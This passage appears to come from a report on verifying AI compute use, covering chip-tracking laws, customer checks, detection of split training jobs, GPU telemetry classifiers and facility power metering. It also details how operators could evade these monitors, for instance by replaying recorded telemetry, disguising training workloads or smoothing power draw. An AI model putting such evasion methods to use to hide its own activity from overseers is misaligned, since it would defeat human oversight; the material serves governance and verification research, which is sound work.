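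TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that a program on each server sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. For the two newest generations of chip, which follow the H100's, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine and their configuration intact. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties. A regulator would also have to consider that Nvidia earns its money from the companies it is checking.

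### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include the Act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

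A House committee had approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

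The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists replies to landmark servers as one option, alongside on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. The committee's 2026 text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text specifies "periodic" audits, when they should be random or at very short notice so that nobody has time to move the evidence. The objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it in the detailed rules.

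Critics also fear that the Act would put remote controls into chips. The CAIS Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act's text rules out any requirement for kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. For compute monitoring, the greater weakness is that the Act covers only chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would add nothing to a register of chips inside the United States.

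### Identifying the customer

Even a verifier who knows where every chip is may not know who is using it. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent them in neighbouring countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers.

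The Commerce Department responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, so the limit is low enough to help monitor training too.

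The rule relies on know-your-customer checks, borrowed from banking, in which a company establishes who its customers are and who owns them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether they have owners in restricted countries. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers an intermediary that trains models for a restricted company.

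Checking whether a customer has ties to a restricted country does not provide enough information for a compute inventory. The inventory needs to list every large customer, whatever its nationality, with its ultimate owner, the chips it rents and the sites where they are located. All providers also need to use the same identifier for each customer. Otherwise, a company renting 2,000 chips from each of five providers would look like five medium-sized customers.

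### Detecting a job split among providers

Seferis and Fist (2026) address this problem in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Their term, compute structuring, comes from the practice of dividing a bank transfer into small amounts to avoid a reporting limit. A developer might similarly divide a training run into consecutive jobs, or into simultaneous jobs that exchange updates.

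They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run a frontier training job.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network speeds and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body, using identifiers in place of names.
- Developers want a new model within about 18 months, so a method that forces them to take three years or more has succeeded.

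The method first sorts jobs by three measures: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or all three measures exceed their limits, and as potential training if only one or two do. The limit on total operations must be far below the legal threshold, or a training run split into smaller jobs would go undetected. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

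The second stage adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. Four consecutive jobs of 3 × 10^25 operations would each fall below the legal threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26 and would prompt an inspection. The method adds up simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a certain amount of data, then checks combinations of consecutive and simultaneous jobs. It also flags a high average rate of computation, so splitting a run into smaller jobs does not help a developer who wants to finish quickly.

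Seferis and Fist go through the ways of splitting or disguising a job and argue that the method would catch each one, but they did not test it on real or simulated cloud records. Part of their argument is persuasive, because a developer who adds misleading activity to a training job still has to run the operations that training requires.

They concede that the method could fail if separate groups of chips could train almost independently. Researchers have already reduced the communication between groups about 500-fold, although only for models of up to a billion parameters on 32 GPUs. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. If a run needed 100,000 updates and the groups exchanged data only once every 500 updates, each group would still send 40 terabytes. That much traffic is easy to notice if providers can tell where the data went. The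 method therefore requires records of which jobs communicated with each other, not just each job's total traffic.

False alarms may be a greater practical problem. To stop anyone from performing 10^26 operations in under three years, the limit on speed would have to be about 10^18 operations per second, which 1,000 H100s can reach at full speed. The method counts the rented chips' theoretical maximum speed, so an honest operator running a chatbot on 6,000 H100s would be at six times the limit. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect only a few companies to be involved.

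That expectation looks too optimistic. At 40% utilisation, about 5,300 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 18 months, and many smaller cloud companies could probably supply that many. Adding up jobs by customer works only if the identity checks reveal when two customers have the same owner. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the limits would also need regular review as algorithms improve.

### Signs of an incomplete inventory

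The most direct test for missing chips is to subtract those that are registered, in stock, in transit or destroyed from the number produced. Published estimates are far too rough for this. Epoch AI's figures for chips sold and chips operating differ by 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 40 clusters of 100,000. Ordinary delivery delays could explain the whole difference, so a verifier would need serial numbers and delivery dates to tell whether a cluster was missing.

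Even a complete sales ledger may not show where chips end up if a buyer passes them on. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer when it was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the allegations are true, Nvidia's sales records could be correct even though the chips, or the computing they provided, went elsewhere.

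Other signs come from comparing records that different organisations keep. Each has innocent explanations, so the table also gives a way to investigate.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries exceed registered chips | Chips are in transit or awaiting installation | Trace the missing serial numbers through each buyer |
| A country imports more chips than its registered sites could power | Sites are under construction, or the chips have moved on legally | Compare customs records and visit the sites |
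| A building draws more power than its declared load needs | Other tenants, or inefficient cooling | Meter each tenant separately |
| A registered chip stops replying, or replies too late | Repairs or a network fault | Ask to see the chip |
| A customer requests repairs for a chip that is not on the register | A clerical error | Trace it from its last known owner |
| A cloud company bills for more chip-hours than its registered chips can supply | It rents extra capacity from another provider | Match the hours with the other provider's records |

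Employees may notice a discrepancy before it appears in any of these records. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal diversion, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Such rewards could be especially useful for finding small sites, whose power use would not stand out.

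## Collecting usage records from schedulers, clouds and chips

A register of chips doesn't record what the chips are doing. Operators and cloud companies already keep records of this to bill customers, share out machines and spot faults. If the chatbot company that secretly trains a model at night rents its 4,000 chips from a cloud company, the training might not change its bill, but it would probably change the traffic between its machines.

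### Bills, job logs and network traffic

Most of the following table draws on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which used privacy policies and six interviews with cloud providers in 2023 and 2024 to work out what data the providers collect.

| Record | What it shows | How often | Who could alter it | What it reveals about customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | Type and number of chips rented, and for how long | Seconds to hours for rental on demand, days to months for reservations | The provider; a customer could hardly do so | Identity, spending and scale |
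| Scheduler logs | Which job had which chips, and when | Whenever a job starts or stops | Whoever runs the scheduler | Names of jobs and working patterns |
| Cluster-management data | Power use, faults and the state of each machine | Varies by operator | The operator | How heavily a customer uses its machines |
| Network volumes | Which machines exchange data, and how much leaves the cluster | Continuous metering, with totals at intervals the operator chooses | The provider; a customer can change its traffic, but this slows its work | Which outside parties it exchanges data with |
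| On-chip counters | How busy each chip is | Once a second or faster | Whoever controls the host computer | Approximate model size, and when the customer trains |

Bills give only an upper limit on training compute. A company that has reserved 4,000 chips pays for them even if it leaves them idle every night. A month's rental would allow about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times what the night training used. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this upper limit a theoretical compute budget. An empirical budget uses measurements of the chips at work and comes closer to the customer's real usage.

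A scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to machines. Its log could show a new job taking over the chatbot's chips every night, but the company might give that job a harmless name or run the training inside a job it had already declared. The log is also independent of the company only if someone else runs the scheduler. A customer that rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines without the provider's software, runs all the software itself, including the scheduler. The provider then has trouble reading the chips' counters but still controls its own network.

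This makes network records especially useful to a verifier. The cloud company could notice the night training from the exchange of gradients between machines, without reading the data. Models too large for one machine also cause traffic between machines when they serve customers, so the company would have to allow for that.

Cloud records are valuable in large part because someone other than the AI developer keeps them. That advantage disappears at companies such as Google and Meta, which run models in their own data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a developer and a provider within one company may collude, and suggests whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases. Close commercial partnerships between developers and separate cloud companies could also make the records less independent.

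### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's chips measure their own state, and software on the host computer can collect the readings with almost no effect on the work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters: chip utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and the rates of data entering and leaving the chip over its connection to the host.

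Nvidia's utilisation counter measures the share of time the chip was running anything at all, so it can read 100% while the chip performs only a small fraction of the operations it could. A verifier who multiplied this reading by the chip's top speed would overestimate the compute. Counters that measure activity in the chip's matrix-multiplication units give a better estimate.

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because none of the nine counters contains prompts, code or model parameters. It protects business secrets less well, since several months of readings could show a competitor when a company started training its next model and roughly how many chips it used.

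Operators already have tools for collecting such readings across a fleet. TechSpot explains that Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager reads the counters on each machine, its Base Command schedules jobs, and its fleet service collects readings from many sites. That service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

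Fleet Intelligence runs a program called an agent on each server. The agent reports on the chips, their connections and the host computer, and the operator can see the readings almost immediately. Nvidia says the agent cannot change the machine's settings, and the company publishes the source code so that customers can check what the agent collects. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period. An outside verifier should therefore copy the readings as they arrive, because the operator could shorten the period and lose the records from the early months of a long training run.

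Nvidia built the service to find faults and underused chips, and does not advertise it as a way to classify work as training or inference. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, installation was voluntary, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that this might limit its value against smugglers. Nvidia has since announced a requirement for overseas neoclouds, which addresses part of that problem. Even there, a verifier would need a register of chips to notice a machine without the software.

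### Turning readings into a workload label

A busy chip may be training a model or serving customers, and one reading is rarely enough to tell which. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of inference and other non-training work on an H100 and calculated how many operations the chip performed for each byte it moved from memory. In 101 of them, the result fell within the range for training. Prefill was one of the kinds of work that overlapped with it. They therefore looked at how readings change over time, in four steps:

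1. They cut the readings into overlapping windows. Their main results use windows of 30 seconds, each of which contains 30 readings from nine counters, or 270 numbers.
2. They reduced each window to 166 features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Another 15 measure how closely utilisation, power and memory readings resemble those from up to 20 seconds earlier. The rest include the rhythm of the power draw and how quickly memory fills.
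3. They gave a classifier examples with the correct labels. They chose a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and then vote.
4. They tested the classifier on runs that it had not learned from. All windows from one run stayed together, because a classifier that had learned from half of a run might recognise the other half without knowing anything general about training.

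The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use first separates AI from other work, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining, and then separates training from inference. For the second step, they removed features that give absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, because the classifier might otherwise learn that a certain power level indicates training on one chip and apply that rule to a chip where it doesn't hold.

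### How accurate the classifier was

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work. The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

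The paper describes the 98.2% in one place as a result for undisguised work and in another as a result for all the data. The second description must be right, because the figure covers 1,396 runs and only 983 were undisguised. The paper also gives three different counts of distinct workloads (162, 152 and 149), but this makes little difference to the conclusions.

Accuracy depended heavily on what was new to the classifier:

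| New to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual runs of familiar kinds | 98.2% |
| An ordinary workload | 97.6% on average |
| A type of GPU | 100% on eight types; the paper gives both 99.8% and 99.4% for the B200 |
| One of 18 families of disguise | 95.2% on average, 59.1% at worst |
| One of two families designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier | 87.4% and 42.6% |

Surprisingly, the classifier scored higher on new GPU types than on familiar ones. It had been trained on many of the same programs running on the other eight types, so the test shows that it can handle a new chip but doesn't show whether it can handle a new chip running new programs. Variety in the training examples also matters. When Rahman and Tajdari used examples from only one consumer GPU, accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%.

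The 95.2% figure weights every family of disguise equally, but an operator trying to hide something would choose the one that worked best. The more relevant figure is therefore 42.6% if the operator has a copy of the classifier, and 59.1% if not. Once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the classifier's training data, it detected that disguise every time. A real verifier would have no examples until it caught somebody using the disguise. Signature checks avoid this problem because they need recordings only of permitted work.

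A detection rate of 42.6% might be enough if the misses were random, since a large training run lasts for weeks and provides thousands of windows. But the figure is an average over three variants of one disguise, and the classifier may consistently miss one of them. Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising a frontier training run would waste too much compute to be worthwhile, but they leave measuring how much the most successful disguises waste to future work.

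They also argue that training has a physical signature that nobody can remove. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a token uses roughly three times the energy of just processing it. This holds per token, but a chip that processes three times as many tokens for customers could use just as much energy. The energy difference is useful to a verifier who can also confirm how many tokens the operator processed.

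False alarms would be a problem in a large fleet. A chip produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day. If it spent the whole day serving customers, a 3.1% error rate would mean about 89 false flags, or nearly 900,000 a day across 10,000 such chips, so the verifier would have to judge hours of activity together. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that even a 5% error rate may be too high for a provider that has to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

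All these results come from machines with at most eight GPUs. Disguised training was easier to detect when spread over several GPUs than on one, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, and Rahman and Tajdari expect large clusters to remain distinctive. However, they did not test a large cluster, a model serving many users at once, as most chips in the invented clusters do, or the training of a model with more than 70 billion parameters. The 98.2% result is therefore good evidence that the counters contain the necessary information, but it is not an estimate of how well a verifier would do in a data centre.

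### Profiling, timing and memory tests

A profiler records much more detail than the ordinary counters because it measures each kernel, one of the small programs that a chip runs one after another. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that used 24 such measurements to identify types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy. That accuracy is not comparable with the 98.2%, because telling types of inference apart is a different task. Rahman and Tajdari also report that the profiling added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so the work took 13 to 54 times as long. Even at the lower figure, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would do the work of fewer than 800. Profiling might still suit a short spot check on a few chips.

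*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) proposes tests for cases in which the verifier trusts neither the chip's counters nor the computer that reads them. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number, and the chip must return the right answer within a set time. If the chip is also running other work, the two jobs compete and the answer takes longer.

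Three of the puzzles from Monfared and colleagues strain different parts of the chip. One is a memory-intensive search, another is a chain of calculations that the chip must do in order, and the third uses the large matrix multiplications that AI models depend on. They ran the puzzles on an older T4 chip or an H100 while language models were using the same chip, and solving times generally rose with the load.

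The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills most of the memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip must fetch the data back over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to see in 550 measurements.

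Monfared and colleagues did not report an accuracy for any of the four tests, set alarm thresholds, or calculate how often the tests would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. They found that the three puzzles noticeably increased power use and that running them continuously slowed legitimate work. The memory test had a negligible effect on power and speed, but it takes up 60 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory on a standard H100, which an operator serving a large model could not spare.

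The tests also measure how occupied a chip is, not what it is doing. The memory test is therefore most promising for chips that the operator declares idle, whose memory is free anyway. In the earlier profile for 10,000 GPUs, chips that were idle, spare or under repair accounted for a tenth of the chip-hours. The verifier would need to test all the supposedly idle chips at once, because Monfared and colleagues' method can distinguish between GPU models but not between two GPUs of the same model. Otherwise the operator could run the test on a chip that really was idle in place of one that was training.

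### Why the operator can falsify the readings

The most serious weakness of ordinary telemetry is that it reaches the verifier through the operator's software. The chip takes a reading, a driver passes it to the host computer, and an agent sends it over the network. An operator who controls the host can change the numbers on the way. The chatbot company could record the readings from a normal day of customer traffic and resend them while it trained a model at night. Even a perfect classifier would then label the night's work as inference, because the readings it received came from inference.

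Monfared and colleagues say that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has interfered with the readings, so all their accuracy figures depend on the verifier being able to rule out such interference.

Usage records are more trustworthy when the suspect is a cloud customer and the provider is honest. The customer controls its own programs but not the host they run on, so it can disguise its work but cannot alter the provider's readings. Bare-metal rental removes much of this protection. If the provider is the suspect, comparing bills, job logs and counters can expose careless falsification, but a provider that controls all three can make them agree.

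### Attested telemetry and tamper-resistant hardware

Attested telemetry would let a verifier confirm which chip produced a reading and that nobody had changed it since. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. The monitoring software must read the counters from a source that the operator cannot alter. The readings must be signed with a key held in the hardware, and must include a fresh number from the verifier so that the operator cannot reuse old ones. Finally, the verifier needs proof that the monitoring software is the approved version, because the operator could otherwise install software that labels every workload as inference.

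*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider set of features that designers could build into chips to report how much compute a training run used, which chips were connected together and where they were. The building blocks include secure meters and counters that can only increase. A verifier could read such a counter at the start and end of a month and subtract to find how many operations the chip had performed. The chatbot company's total would include the 10^24 operations of night training even if the company had hidden them inside a declared job. Comparing that total with the work that customers received would reveal the excess.

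Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence cryptographically checks the firmware and configuration of the two newest generations of chip every day or on request. Nvidia does not advertise signatures on the usage readings, so a chip could pass this check while the host computer sent false figures for the chip's power and utilisation.

Signatures would also be unreliable if the operator could extract the key. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have broken the protected modes of several processors, including Nvidia's, in one case at low cost, and that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from its protection. An operator has the chips in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack them. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to attackers with state resources among the problems researchers still have to solve, along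 with privacy and the variety of chips and networks in use.

New hardware would also take years to spread through the world's stock of chips. O'Gara and colleagues stress the long lead time between designing a feature and producing it commercially, and most of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still lack the feature unless owners could retrofit it. Even a perfectly secure counter would not help the classifier recognise the disguises it missed in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, because those tests already assumed that the readings had not been falsified.

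### When ordinary records are enough

Existing records are probably enough for a company overseeing its own teams. A researcher hiding a large training run from management would have to falsify the job log, the chip readings and the internal bill, which different teams usually control. The company can make falsification harder by automatically sending copies of these records to staff who do not run the jobs.

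Usage records can also support an outside audit if the operator cooperates and the law punishes false records. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a procedure in which the provider verifies a large customer's identity, collects a declaration of its intended work and checks the declaration with an automatic classifier. People then investigate the doubtful cases. An auditor should place most weight on records from a cloud company with no stake in the developer's success, and should treat any period with missing readings as unverified. Such an audit is better at finding errors and casual misreporting than at proving that a determined company did no secret training.

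Rival states should not rely on these records. Inspectors could still use them to decide which buildings and hours to examine, but they would need measurements from equipment that the operator cannot alter.

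## Measuring power with meters the operator does not control

The readings from a verifier's own power meter never pass through the operator's chips or software. To mislead the verifier, the operator would have to change the work itself or the electrical equipment in front of the meter. Moment-to-moment changes in power may show whether chips are training models or serving customers, and the total energy used over a month may show how much work they did. Researchers tested both ideas in 2026 and had much more success recognising training than measuring the amount of work.

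### Why training draws power differently

On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is the optimiser update, a step that inference lacks. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving parameters and gradients in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and the chip briefly draws less current.

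Across a cluster, training has a slower power cycle, which repeats about once a second. All the chips compute at high power, then exchange gradients at lower power. They stay in step because no chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. If 10,000 chips each draw 300 watts less at the same moment, the site's demand falls by 3 megawatts. If they do so at unrelated moments, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the typical fluctuation is about 30 kilowatts.

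Serving customers produces unrelated fluctuations in power draw. Requests arrive irregularly, the software adds and removes them at every decode step, and prefill causes a short burst whenever a new prompt comes in. Total power may vary a great deal, but not in a regular cycle.

Electrical engineers already treat the regular power swings of AI training as a nuisance. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may lose 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second each time a training iteration ends, which happens every few seconds. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the same abrupt change appears at the rack, the substation and the grid connection. Well-written training software can make the swing smaller by letting chips exchange data while they compute.

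### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could recognise training from the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cable and recorded five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. Of their 930 ordinary traces, 680 come from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 come from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

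They reduced each trace to 30 features, such as the share of the signal at different frequencies, and left out the absolute strength of the current. They then used a random forest to predict whether the work was AI and, if so, whether it was training. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. Always predicting "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The verifier would not need such fast readings. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 readings a second, because nearly all the useful signal is at low frequencies. Slower recording should be cheaper and would probably reveal less about the operator's models. Such leaks matter because other researchers have reconstructed the design of neural networks from chips' physical emissions.

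Gargiulo and Kulp made the comparison easier by arranging for every training trace to contain at least one complete optimiser update, which a verifier could not do. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that an iteration in a large cluster can take up to ten seconds. A five-second trace could therefore miss the update, so a verifier would need longer recordings.

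Their inference traces also contain only prefill, not decode, so the 97% applies to a narrower task than telling training from all the work of serving customers. Kimpson included decode when he tested his signature check with the same kind of probe.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training that they had disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the other. Adding a test for the optimiser update raised the lower result to at least 98%, but they designed that test for that particular disguise, so it might do worse against a new one. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which they report the effect.

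These results look better than the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier scored on a similar disguise, but they come from one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test other types of chip or several chips training a model together.

### Following the rhythm of a whole site

A facility meter would measure the combined power draw of thousands of chips, their cooling and other equipment. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from such a site, so they simulated one. In the simulation, one large job takes 90% of the power used for AI, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either training or inference, and the verifier has to tell which.

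An obvious method is to look for a strong oscillation at one fixed frequency. This works poorly because the rhythm drifts. A hot chip or a congested network connection can slow every iteration for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
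2. In each frame, measure the strength of the oscillation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Compare each with the typical strength in that frame to get its contrast.
3. Choose one frequency in every frame, so that together they form the path with the highest score. A path gains from high contrast and loses a point for each step up or down in frequency.
4. Report training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of the simulated inference traces exceed.

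The score is:

score = (total contrast along the path − frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

A real rhythm scores well even if its frequency drifts, because the path loses few points by following it. Random fluctuations may be strong in any one frame, but their strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame, and a path that follows it loses points at every jump.

When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected every training run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. The better of two fixed-frequency methods detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% of those with slight drift and 23% of those with moderate drift.

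A fairly simple meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and each reading averages the power over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings would need to take about 3.4 a second. If a meter averages over a full second and the training cycle also lasts a second, every reading covers one complete cycle and the rhythm disappears. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. The hourly power figures in the earlier profile for 10,000 GPUs would be useless for detecting this rhythm.

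The tracker may miss some ordinary training with slow cycles. It searches for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, while *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of one to ten seconds. A slow cycle with abrupt changes also produces faster overtones, which the tracker might detect, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. A verifier could use longer frames to search for slower cycles.

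How well the 96% applies to real sites depends on how realistic the simulation is. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of the simulation on published measurements, and their assumed 30% drop in power during communication is much smaller than the drops reported in *EasyRider*. They had to devise their own model of inference and have not compared it with measured power. If real inference is more regular than in their model, the tracker will raise more false alarms. Data for checking this are scarce, although *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides recordings of GPU power during fine-tuning and inference.

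### Combining five-minute results over a day

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 288 five-minute windows in a day would produce about three false alarms at an honest site, so the verifier needs to combine the results from all the windows into one decision.

Kimpson and colleagues do this by treating each window as a bet against the operator's innocence. They compare its score with those of 5,000 simulated windows in which the large job is inference. The share that score at least as high is the window's p-value, p. They turn this into a factor:

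factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window that scores higher than 99% of the comparison windows has a p-value of 0.01 and a factor of 5. A window that scores in the middle has a p-value of 0.5 and a factor of about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with a factor of 5 would be enough, since 5^5 is 3,125.

The formula makes the factors average 1 for an honest site, so the product has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches, provided the windows are independent and the comparison windows resemble the real site. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

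Most of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried had little effect. The tracker detected training in at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings. For the day-long test, they used the strongest disguise they found, which hid training in 73% of windows. Of 200 disguised runs, the combined test detected 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

Watching for longer would hardly improve the 87%, because for nearly all of the runs that escaped, the factors did not grow on average. The operator would still need much more compute to disguise a run. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody has measured this increase for a large model.

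The day-long test also assumes that training continues all day, but the invented chatbot company trains for only six hours a night, after 18 hours of honest service. Since an ordinary window usually has a factor below 1, the product would typically have fallen to about 10^-18 by the time training began. Even if every training window had the largest possible factor, about 35, the alarm would take 14 windows, or 70 minutes. Disguised training might never raise the product enough to trigger the alarm. A verifier could solve this by starting a new test every evening, but each new test adds a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, or up to 3% over a month.

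### Other causes of a training-like rhythm

The tracker detects a steady rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not genuine training, including inference requests that arrive at regular intervals and a power controller that switches up and down. Three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker each labelled every load as training in at least 97% of traces. Large batches of inference, such as a company's own model evaluations, could be mistaken for training in the same way.

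An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known harmless rhythms, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. The verifier would need access to the site's equipment to build the list, and an operator who knew what the list contained might be able to exploit it.

The tracker is much more useful at a site where the operator has declared only inference than at one where some training is permitted. In the earlier profile, the operator declared 12% of its GPU-hours for training, so the verifier should expect a rhythm in the power. The tracker cannot show whether that training took 12% of the chips or 20%.

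Equipment that smooths the power can also remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. Operators have an innocent reason to install it, because large power swings can damage the grid, and *EasyRider* proposes fitting it to every rack. The verifier then needs a meter either between the smoothing equipment and the chips or on the equipment itself, which would charge and discharge in the same rhythm. Smoothing mostly shifts energy by a few seconds, so it should have little effect on a monthly total.

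### How much hidden work a power reading can exclude

Total energy is difficult to use as a measure of compute because every operation uses energy, but not the same amount. The amount depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, of the operations measured on one Nvidia A100, the one that used the most energy used 25 times as much as the one that used the least.

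They ask how much work an operator could hide without the meter showing more energy than an honest operator might have used. They make two assumptions:

- The verifier can trust the meter. Nobody can forge its readings, and its random errors average out.
- The verifier can trust the declared work to have happened. The operator may have done more than it declared, but not less.

The measured energy has three parts: the energy for declared work, the energy for hidden work and overhead such as idle power and cooling. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but only a range for the energy that each one used, and only a range for the overhead. It has to accept any total up to the top of both ranges. If the true values are at the bottom, the difference is available for hidden work:

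energy limit = (range of energy for declared work + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its energy.

Hidden work must also fit on the machine. Suppose the declared operations take up half of what a chip could do at top speed. At least half the time is then unavailable for anything else. In the other half, hidden work in a number format that runs twice as fast could perform as many operations as the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period. The general rule is:

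capacity limit = share of the machine left free × speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one

In the example, this is 0.5 × 2 = 1 whole machine. The bound on hidden work is the smaller of the two limits, since hidden work needs both energy and time.

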